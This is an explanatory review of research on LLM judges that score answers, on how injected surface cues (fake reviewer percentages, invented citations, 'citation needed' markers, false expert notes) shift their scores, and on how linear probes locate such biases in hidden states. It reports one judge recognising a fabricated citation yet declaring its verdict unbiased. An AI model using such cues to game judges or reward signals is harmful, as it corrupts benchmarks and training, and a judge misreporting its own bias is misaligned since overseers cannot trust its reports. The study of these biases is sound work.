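# Linear Probe Directions for Judging Biases in Language Models, and Whether They Carry Over Between Architectures

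## LLM judges, hidden states and linear probes

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, either by scoring an answer or by picking the better of two. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because open-ended answers rarely match an answer key word for word. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names two main uses. Judges supply the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and they supply reward signals in training, where a model learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly. A judge that overrates answers with footnotes will therefore tend to teach another model to write footnotes.

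Some of these mistakes are regular enough to study, and researchers have begun to look for their source in the numbers the judge computes between reading an answer and scoring it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, report that each kind of bias they tested has its own direction in these numbers, which a very simple classifier can find.

Their judges work by scoring, on a scale from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues mostly used the other format, pairwise comparison, on the grounds that context easily sways a judge that has to name a number without a reference answer. The default prompt in the work of Xu and colleagues tells the judge to be very strict, to keep scores of 7 and above for truly exceptional answers, and to output a single integer and nothing else. (Their formal definition gives the judge a question and an answer. The prompt templates they print have a slot for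 the answer only.)

### One answer, with and without a cue

One example from Xu and colleagues uses a multiple-choice question about where a man is when he lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replied in three sentences that the man is on moss and looking at trees, that forests have both, and that the answer is therefore option B, the forest. The researchers then produced variants of this reply for the judge to score.

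| Version | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | The three sentences |
| Bandwagon, unfavourable | The same sentences, then a note that 19% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality |
| Bandwagon, favourable | The same sentences, then a note that puts the figure at 96% |
| Authority, unfavourable | A "citation needed" marker after each of the first two sentences, then a note that no cited source supports the claims |
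| Authority, favourable | An academic-style citation to "Allen, 2011" in the second sentence, then a matching reference |

The man is in a forest in all five. Text of this kind, which someone adds to an answer or changes in it while leaving the factual content alone, is a surface cue. A judging bias is a systematic change in the judge's score that a surface cue causes. If $s(x)$ is the score for input $x$, and $T$ is the operation that inserts the cue, an unbiased judge satisfies

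$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many inputs. A single answer that drops from 6 to 5 proves little, since any small change of wording can tip a judge between neighbouring integers. A drop in the average over thousands of answers is another matter, and the unfavourable bandwagon note lowers the mean score of one widely used judge by about a point and a half.

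Bandwagon bias is a change in score caused by a claim about what most other people think of the answer. Authority bias is a change caused by signs of credibility, such as citations or credentials, or by a statement that they are missing. Different papers test these biases in slightly different ways. Ye and colleagues put the bandwagon claim in the judge's instructions ("90% believe that" one answer is better), whereas Xu and colleagues attach it to the answer itself.

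### From the prompt to the score

The judge first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is just an ordered list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so every token carries a running total up through the stack:

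$$h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l.$$

Here $u_l$ is what layer $l$ contributes, and $h_l$ is the token's hidden state after that layer (many papers call it an activation). Most current chat models are "decoder-only" transformers, in which attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The judge's prompt ends where the score should begin, so the next token is the score. The note about the 19% of reviewers appears many tokens earlier, so it can lower the score only if attention carries information from it into the final token's hidden state.

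For that reason Xu and colleagues record the hidden state of the token immediately before the score, after every layer. This token is part of the prompt's closing instructions or formatting, and its own meaning is unimportant, but its hidden state contains the information that has collected there. They also tried averaging the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens and found much the same geometry, with noisier directions.

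An intermediate layer is any layer between the first and the last. Models differ in how many layers they have and in how long their hidden states are. Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that serves as the main judge in this work, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B has hidden states of 5,120 numbers, and Google's Gemma-3-12B has hidden states of 3,840. The same layer number can therefore be at a different relative depth in each model. Layer 25 is more than three quarters of the way up a model with 32 layers, but only about halfway up one with 48.

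### The probe, its vector and its readout

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some property of the input from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns large positive totals into probabilities near 1 and large negative ones into probabilities near 0. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states from two groups of inputs and labels one group 1 and the other 0. An optimiser then adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the predictions to the labels as closely as possible, while the judge's own weights stay frozen.

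Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and training produced $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. A hidden state of $(1, 1)$ gives $3 + 4 - 5 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the probe puts it in the first group. A hidden state of $(1, 0)$ gives $-2$ and a probability of about 0.12.

The weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the hidden state, so it also defines a direction in the same space. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary where the probe assigns equal probability to both classes. Dividing $w$ by its length, which is 5 in the example, gives the classifier vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one. Projecting a hidden state $h$ onto $v$ gives a single number, the readout $v \cdot h$, which is 1.4 for the first hidden state above and 0.6 for the second. An input with a higher readout also has a higher probability under the probe.

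For unfavourable cues, such as the bandwagon note, Xu and colleagues fit the probe to two groups of hidden states. The first comes from plain answers. The second comes from answers with the cue, but only where the cue lowered the score by at least two points and the hidden state lies farther from the cluster of plain answers than nine tenths of the plain answers do. They leave out answers that carried the cue and kept their score. They defend this as a case-control design, on the grounds that there is no scoring failure to explain where the score did not change.

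Two measures recur in this literature. Cosine similarity tells how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which are perpendicular, it is 0, and for exact opposites it is $-1$. Two random directions in the plane can easily have a cosine of 0.5, but nearly all random pairs of 4,096-number vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below 0. A cosine of 0.5 between two such vectors is therefore much larger than chance would produce, though they are still far from pointing the same way.

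AUC is the probability that a readout ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. If two biased cases have readouts of 1.4 and 0.9, and two unbiased cases have 0.6 and 1.0, three of the four biased-unbiased pairs are in the right order (0.9 against 1.0 is not), and the AUC is 0.75. On three held-out benchmarks, a detector that Xu and colleagues built from such readouts predicted which answers would lose at least a point with an AUC of 0.82.

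Researchers can also use a direction in an experiment called steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and check whether the output changes.

### How a measuring device became a direction

Linear probes for neural networks go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every layer, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block.

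A later layer of an image model cannot contain more information about a picture than the pixels did, but Alain and Bengio explained that the form of the information changes. A printout of a lion photograph's raw bytes contains everything the photograph does, yet nobody would recognise the lion from it. A linear probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. With an LLM judge, we can already see from the text that the prompt contains a note about reviewers. The probe tests whether some trace of that note, in a form a weighted sum can pick up, has reached the hidden state that produces the score.

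Research on language had started along the same road slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to work of 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Others soon probed the hidden states of translation systems and the vectors that stand for whole sentences. In nearly all of this work the result was an accuracy figure. If the probe did well, researchers concluded that the model had learned something about, say, parts of speech, and they had little reason to look at the weights. (Belinkov's main complaint is that early studies took for granted that the model uses what the probe finds.)

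Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made the weights the object of interest. To capture a concept such as "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and a pile of random pictures, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups at one layer of an image network, and took the vector at right angles to the boundary. They called it a concept activation vector. Then they asked how the network's score for "zebra" would respond to a tiny push along it:

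$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(h + \epsilon v) - f(h)}{\epsilon},$$

where $f$ is the part of the network above that layer. Steering is the same push at full size.

Two of Kim and colleagues' observations matter for judges. Training a classifier to separate any two sets of pictures yields a vector, even if both sets are random, so they typically retrained with about 500 different random sets and kept a concept only if the results were stable. They also sorted pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO", and pinstripes ranked highest. The classifier had presumably picked up the suits and ties that the pictures of chief executives had in common.

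*α-TCAV* (2026) still defines a concept vector as the one orthogonal to the separating plane. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that this vector depends on which examples the researcher happens to draw.

In language models, researchers combined this idea with attempts to change behaviour. Turner and colleagues (2023) proposed activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's hidden states on contrasting prompts and adds it to the hidden states while the model writes. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider programme and split it into reading, which locates a concept such as honesty in the hidden states, and control, which alters the hidden states to change the model's behaviour.

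Researchers began applying linear probes to LLM judges late. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters to predict which of two texts human raters would prefer. The probes usually agreed with the raters better than the models' stated verdicts did. Their aim was to extract the judge's good judgement, while Xu and colleagues used probes to study its errors.

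One question about a classifier vector labelled "bandwagon" is whether the label is right. The vector separates two groups of hidden states, but the groups differ in more than whether the text mentions other people's opinions. The texts behind one group also have a bracketed note at the end, a percentage and a disapproving tone, and because of how the researchers selected them, the judge is about to give them a much lower score. The classifier may be detecting any of these differences instead. This is also a practical concern, since *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes for harmful requests that fell from 98.8% on familiar data to 7.5% on an unseen set.

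The other question is whether the vector is specific to one model. Cosine similarity is undefined between a direction with 4,096 dimensions and one with 5,120. Even if the dimensions matched, the cosine would be weak evidence, because, as Alain and Bengio remark, two separately trained copies of the same network may give their neurons entirely different roles. Showing that two judges share a bandwagon direction requires either a way to translate between their hidden states or a test of what the direction does when transferred to the second model.

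## Scoring experiments: what the cues do to judges

Researchers have used "bandwagon" to mean different behaviours, and a direction with that label can only be as clear as the behaviour it is named after. In an early test, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed a judge two answers, added a line saying that 85% of people believe one of the two systems is better, and asked which answer was more coherent. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, introduced in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, has 50 questions with answers from 16 models. According to *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the judge compares every pair of answers to each question (6,000 pairs in all), and researchers then check whether its choice changes when the cue is added. Across CoBBLEr's six kinds of bias, judges showed signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, according to *Cheap, Consistent,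 Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

Ye and colleagues kept the pairwise format and added authority bias, which they define as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures regardless of the evidence. Their cue is a book citation invented by a language model and attached to one of the answers, not a statement by an authority figure. In their example, a made-up book on decimal comparison is cited to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. They tested each of the two biases on 150 samples and reported a robustness rate, which is the share of samples where the judge's choice stays the same after the cue is added.

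The robustness rate is a blunt measure because it counts every changed choice as bias, whatever the reason for the change. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, choose between a right and a wrong answer. It chose correctly 66.2% of the time without a cue, 71.3% when told that 90% of people choose the right answer, and 63.3% when told that 90% choose the wrong one. When the claim favored the right answer, the model changed its choice in 25.3% of cases. If every reply named one of the two options, the net gain of 5.1 points means that about 15% of choices moved from wrong to right and about 10% moved from right to wrong, against the claimed majority. Either the model's choices are unstable or the cue disturbs them in some way unrelated to its content.

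Larger models resist these biases better, though unevenly. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers for each kind of bias and counted how often they still picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Correct with bandwagon cue | Correct with authority cue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 51.0% |

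Gemma's accuracy with the authority cue is about chance. The two columns use different question sets, so we can't conclude from them that authority is the stronger cue. Yin and colleagues also report no accuracy on the same pairs without cues. Still, adding a warning about authority bias to the prompt raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, so the cue probably causes a good part of the errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

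### Seven cues and a ten-point scale

Xu and colleagues instead measured how far a cue moves the score of a single answer. They drew 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and social reasoning. For each of the 4,500 questions, a model picked at random from a set of six wrote an answer. The researchers then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven cue types, and had seven judges score the resulting 63,000 altered answers.

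Llama-3.1-8B gave the plain answers an average of 5.84. The table has its averages for the altered ones.

| Cue type | Favourable / unfavourable version | Favourable mean | Unfavourable mean | Shared shift $c$ | Content shift $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers liked it / disliked it | 5.38 | 4.28 | −1.01 | 0.55 |
| Authority | Invented citation / "citation needed" | 5.86 | 5.05 | −0.39 | 0.41 |
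| Diversity | Author from a well-regarded / badly regarded group | 5.65 | 4.90 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| Refinement | "Carefully revised" / "raw AI output" | 6.61 | 5.27 | +0.10 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer / shorter wording | 6.00 | 5.24 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" / "GPT-2:" in front | 5.85 | 5.46 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly / emotional wording | 6.01 | 5.77 | +0.05 | 0.12 |

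The last two columns are arithmetic on the means. Suppose a cue has two effects that simply add. One comes from having a cue of that type at all, and the other comes from its content and is equally large in both directions. With $s_0$ for the plain average and $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the favourable and unfavourable averages,

$$s_+ = s_0 + c + d, \qquad s_- = s_0 + c - d,$$

so that

$$c = \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2} - s_0, \qquad d = \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2}.$$

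For bandwagon this gives $c = 4.83 - 5.84 = -1.01$ and $d = 0.55$. On this account, any note about reviewers lowers the answer's score by about one point, and the reviewers' opinion then raises or lowers it by about half a point. Nearly two thirds of the 1.56-point drop after bad reviews would come from the presence of the note alone.

Additivity is an assumption that two averages cannot test. Bad reviews may really lower the score by 1.56 points, and good ones may lower it for a separate reason. Either way, praise from reviewers lowers the score, whereas a judge that followed the crowd would have raised it. The drop averages 0.46 points and appears on all nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.18 on the school mathematics set GSM8K to 0.78 on CommonsenseQA.

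Why would praise hurt? One possible reason is where the note stands. The judge's prompt marks the start and end of the response, and the note is part of the answer that goes between these markers. The judge therefore reads a response that advertises its own reviews, and a strict grader may well mark that down. But the favourable refinement cue is also a bracketed note in which the response praises itself, and it raises the score by 0.77, more than any other cue. So Llama-3.1-8B does not simply dislike notes or boasting. It may dislike statistics that it has no way to check, but that is a guess. A note saying that reviewers had read the answer, without their verdict, would be an easy way to measure $c$ directly, and the design has no such condition. (Xu and colleagues did vary the percentage over five levels in a later experiment, but only to find the most damaging wording.)

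The other six judges also penalise more than they reward. Unfavourable cues lower the average by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, and favourable cues raise it by between 0.02 and 0.18. Even the favourable figures are generous, because these averages leave out bandwagon and diversity, the two types whose favourable versions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores. Llama's own average gain is 0.24 on this measure, but only 0.07 over all seven types and all 4,500 questions. (The comparison between judges uses a test subset. Xu and colleagues put it at 2,700 questions, although the 40% share they describe would be 1,800.)

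A score ceiling is unlikely to explain why the cues don't raise the scores of good answers, since plain answers average only 5.27 when GPT-4.1 judges them under the strict prompt. Under a lenient prompt they average 8.46, and the same pattern appears with a larger penalty, 0.75 points instead of 0.36. Prompt wording can therefore double the size of the effect in the same judge. The finding that praise backfires comes from the breakdown by cue type for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the seven judges. The pooled averages for the other six don't show whether praise backfires with them too.

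### An authority cue without an authority

The word "authority" covers several manipulations in this literature. Ye and colleagues add a reference to an invented book. Yin and colleagues add invented citations, famous institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and leave the right one plain. Wang and colleagues state that research shows an option to be correct. In each case the cue lends credibility to an answer, and the bias is the judge's tendency to believe that answer because of it.

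The favourable cue of Xu and colleagues, an invented academic citation, is the same kind of cue. It moves Llama-3.1-8B's score by a negligible 0.02 points. Their large authority effect, a drop of 0.79, comes from the unfavourable version with the "citation needed" markers, which includes no expert and no one's opinion about the answer. Since they fit their authority vector to unfavourable cases, it can at best represent a complaint about missing sources, and assuming that it also governs deference to experts would be a mistake.

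The split into $c$ and $d$ is also less meaningful here than for bandwagon. The two bandwagon reviewer notes differ in little more than a percentage, but a citation and a "citation needed" marker have no obvious shared part for $c$ to measure.

Invented citations sway the judges tested by Yin and colleagues but not Llama-3.1-8B, and the scoring format probably matters. In a pairwise comparison, a slight preference is enough to reverse the result, while on a ten-point scale the same preference may never move an answer to the next integer. Yin and colleagues also use a stronger cue, adding institutions and jargon to the citation. Their authority pairs come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answer is often tempting even without the cue.

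The drop varies by subject. It is largest on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions (1.25 points), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (1.18 points). It is only about 0.4 points on school mathematics and common sense. Xu and colleagues infer that the judge treats the markers as information about factual reliability. This seems sensible, since medical claims need sources more than arithmetic does, but it does not explain the 1.05-point drop on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes.

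### Are bad reviews evidence?

Xu and colleagues consider the objection that these effects may not be bias, because reviewer ratings are information. A grader who is unsure about an answer may be right to lower its score after learning that most earlier reviewers disliked it.

A small example makes the point concrete. Suppose half of all answers are good, and that most reviewers like 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Bad reviews then lower the chance that an answer is good from 50% to

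$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Wang and colleagues observe that if a cue predicts correctness even weakly, the best policy may be to use it, so they train their model on data where the crowd is right exactly half the time. The percentages that Xu and colleagues attach are invented and don't predict correctness, but the judge has no way to detect this.

The same example implies that good reviews should raise the chance to about 64%, but Llama-3.1-8B lowers its score. The objection can explain the content shift of 0.55, but explaining the shared shift of −1.01 requires a further assumption, such as that answers which quote their own good reviews tend to be bad. The objection is even weaker for authority, because the markers add almost no information about the answer. The plain answer about the man in the forest has no citations either, as its text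 already shows, yet scores fall when the markers are added.

Two results from other judges also count against the objection. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts, it typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still declared its judgment unbiased. It corrected only 28 of its 106 authority errors through this review, compared with 62 when the original prompt included a warning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to the new system, but still failed the run after a false note from an "expert", scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. This is a single illustrated case, but a judge that has checked the facts has little reason to defer to a note about them.

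Xu and colleagues reason that the judge's behaviour could be rational if competent people also marked down the answers with notes, so they tested this with human raters. Three computer science graduate students compared plain and altered answers, with 250 pairs for each of four cue types. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality on a scale from 1 (the altered answer is much worse) through 3 (the two are equivalent) to 5 (the altered answer is much better). The average rating for overall quality was 2.97 for bandwagon, 2.96 for authority, 2.98 for diversity and 2.99 for refinement.

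An average near 3 could still hide a small difference, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. They set a margin of 0.30 beforehand and checked that each average was reliably above 2.70 and below 3.30. Every rating passed easily. The margin is fairly wide. Scaled to the judge's 1-to-10 range, it is almost 0.7 points, which is more than the judge's own drop of 0.57 for unfavourable refinement notes. But the human averages are so close to 3 that a much narrower margin would have given the same result.

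The main problem is that the raters saw both versions together, so they could see that the answers were identical apart from the added markers or notes. This made the answers to two of the four questions almost certain, because factual consistency meant that the altered version preserved the original's claims, completeness meant that it kept the original's main points, and nothing had been deleted. The study shows that the notes leave the underlying answer as good as it was, which there was little reason to doubt. A judge sees only one version and can't compare it with the original.

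A fairer control would give one group of people the plain answers and another group the answers with notes, and both groups would use the judge's instructions and scale. The notes might sway people too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed both human and LLM judges. If they did, that would not make the effect rational, since people can be biased too, but it would remove the contrast Xu and colleagues rely on.

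How much a grader should care about reviews also depends on what other information it has. Other people's ratings are of little use to someone who can check the answer against the question, but they may be the best evidence available otherwise. This matters because the prompt templates Xu and colleagues print have no slot for the question. They may have put the question in the answer's slot, and the code they promise to release should show whether they did. If they did not, the judge was often grading a choice of option (B) without seeing the question or the other options, and it would be quite reasonable to mark the answer down after bad reviews.

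The unfavourable bandwagon note causes its largest drops on CommonsenseQA (2.46 points) and the science questions of ARC-Challenge (2.13 points). Xu and colleagues suggest that the supposed consensus overrides the judge's own check of the reasoning. The judge could only have done that check properly if it had the question, so the interpretation of these drops depends on whether it did.

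## What a probe's weights can and cannot show

A note about unhappy reviewers lowers Llama-3.1-8B's scores, so it must leave some trace in the hidden state from which the model computes the score. It would be strange if a probe could not find that trace. But researchers who call a classifier vector the "bandwagon direction" are usually claiming more than this, and it helps to separate four claims:

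- Decoding: a linear probe can detect the cue from the hidden state.
- Displacement: the classifier vector is the direction in which the cue moves the hidden state.
- Use: the judge's score depends on where the hidden state lies along that direction.
- Naming: the direction stands for the bias in its label, such as deference to a majority, and not for something that accompanies it.

The decoding claim can be true while the other three are false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that papers often fail to distinguish decoding from use.

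### The weights and the mean difference

Decoding does not establish displacement. Even when a vector separates answers with the note from answers without it, the note generally doesn't move hidden states along that vector, for a reason found in elementary statistics.

Suppose the hidden states of plain answers form a Gaussian cloud around the mean $\mu_0$, and those of answers with the cue form a cloud of the same shape around $\mu_1$. The shape is given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together. For a new hidden state $h$, the log of the ratio between the two probability densities is

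$$\log\frac{p(h \mid \text{cue})}{p(h \mid \text{plain})} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

Both terms contain the same quadratic expression in $h$, with opposite signs. It cancels and leaves $w \cdot h + b$, with

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Adding a constant that depends on how common the cue is to this total, then applying the logistic function, gives the probability of the cue. A linear probe has the same form, so with enough data its weights converge to this $w$. The mean-difference vector is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ alone. It points the same way as $w$ if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but rarely otherwise.

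Take hidden states with two coordinates. The cue raises the first by 1 on average and leaves the second alone, so the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. Both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights point along $(1, -0.8)$, about 39 degrees from the mean difference (a cosine of 0.78). On the first coordinate alone, the two means are 1.00 standard deviation apart. Along $(1, -0.8)$ they still differ by 1, but the variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the means are 1.67 standard deviations apart. This raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.88.

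The second coordinate contains no information about the cue, yet its weight is nearly as large as the first's because it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, and subtracting it removes that shared noise. In a judge, the first coordinate might rise with both the reviewer note and the length of the answer, and the second with length only. A good probe would subtract the second coordinate to remove the effect of length. Someone who read the weights as a description of the note's effect would conclude that the note lowers the second coordinate, but the note doesn't affect it.

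Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two measurement channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The sign of a weight also doesn't show whether the channel rises or falls with the condition.

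They call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data. The direction in which the signal appears in the data is a pattern. For a single filter, multiplying by the covariance turns one into the other:

$$a \propto \Sigma w.$$

In the example above, $\Sigma$ times $(1, -0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which points along the mean difference again. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, which gives the same direction here. This correction takes one matrix multiplication, but a researcher who already has both groups of hidden states could get the same direction by subtracting their means.

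How far apart are the two vectors in actual language models? Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between them,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects almost fully for the covariance, and a very large one gives back the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = 1$ gives $(1, -0.4)$, with a cosine of 0.93 and a separation of 1.39. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best direction in the family reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, so the covariance matters a great deal in practice. The best probe was never the best direction for steering. Xu and colleagues report a cosine of 0.55 to 0.65 between their mean-type and classifier-type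 vectors, which is about what one would expect if the same thing happens in judges.

Preprocessing can also distort a probe's weights. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to unit variance before they train a probe, then divide each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original space. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that this division inflates the weights of coordinates that barely vary. In one small pretrained model, the hidden states varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one.

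### Why high accuracy is cheap

Three points in a plane, not all on one line, can have two kinds of label in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the labels in all eight. With four points it can separate 14 of 16 labellings. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the general number for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, provided that the points have no accidental alignments:

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

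A linear probe can separate $n$ points with $d$ coordinates under every possible labelling if $n$ is at most $d+1$, and under half of the labellings if $n$ is $2(d+1)$. For Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, these values of $n$ are 4,097 and 8,194.

Xu and colleagues keep three of their nine benchmarks out of training. They appear to train on 1,350 (45%) of the 3,000 questions in the other six. If they fit each vector on only those questions, the plain and altered answers for one cue supply at most 2,700 hidden states. A linear probe could then separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were random, so perfect accuracy on the training data would not be evidence of a real difference between them.

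With fewer examples than dimensions, many different weight vectors fit the data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the probe learns. Sadeghi and Becker note that the estimated covariance then has no inverse, which is why they need $\lambda$. Logistic regression usually has a penalty on large weights that has a similar effect. As the penalty grows, the weights turn toward the mean difference, and as it shrinks to zero, they turn toward the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin. The direction therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose, and a paper that interprets the vector should report how much the vector turns when that setting changes.

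A probe that has memorised random labels gets an AUC of about 0.5 on held-out examples, so a high AUC there shows that the label can be decoded. However, the probe may be using any feature that the training and test examples share. If every bandwagon note has the same brackets and nearly the same words, a probe that detects only the brackets will also get a high AUC.

### Control tasks and reworded cues

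The simplest further check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out data in the same way. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores expected by chance. If a probe trained on shuffled labels does well, information has leaked between the training and test sets.

A shuffle, though, destroys all structure, including any that could give a probe an easy way to succeed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore used a control that keeps some structure. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained new probes on those labels. No grammar connects the words to these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

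A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. This is a good argument for linear probes, but 71.2% on held-out sentences is still high for meaningless labels. Testing on held-out sentences did not expose the memorising because the same words recur in new sentences, much as the same note recurs on new answers.

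Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for assuming that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since the hidden states may contain what the random task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A property that a probe learns from few examples takes fewer bits than one it has to memorise.

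Controls for judge probes need to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a good example. It uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the control by an average AUC of 0.284. A similar test for judges could take answers that all have the same bad-reviews note, label them by whether the score fell, and shuffle those labels within each benchmark to create the control. If the real probe still beat the control, it would be detecting something about the judge's reaction, not just the note.

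*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives both biased and unbiased prompts "reasoning guidance" of the same form, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting the presence of an instruction. The guidance recommends a mental shortcut in the biased prompts and warns against it in the others. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy. However, several of the warnings contain phrases like "do not reliably", so a probe that detects warnings or negations could reach the same accuracy without representing any cognitive bias.

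The favourable and unfavourable bandwagon notes make a good pair of this kind because they differ almost only in the percentage. A probe trained to distinguish answers with unfavourable notes from answers with favourable ones therefore isolates the content of the note. If the comparison is instead with answers that have no note, the probe also picks up the presence of a note, which may by itself account for most of the drop in score in Llama-3.1-8B.

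Differently worded cues are a harder test, and a more useful one for checking whether a probe detects the bias it is named after. A bandwagon probe trained on notes with percentages should also respond to "most readers were unimpressed", and to the same claim in the judge's instructions instead of the answer. It should not respond to a bracketed note that 19% of the words in the answer are nouns. If it fails on either count, its accuracy comes at least partly from the form of the notes.

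### Using a direction and naming it

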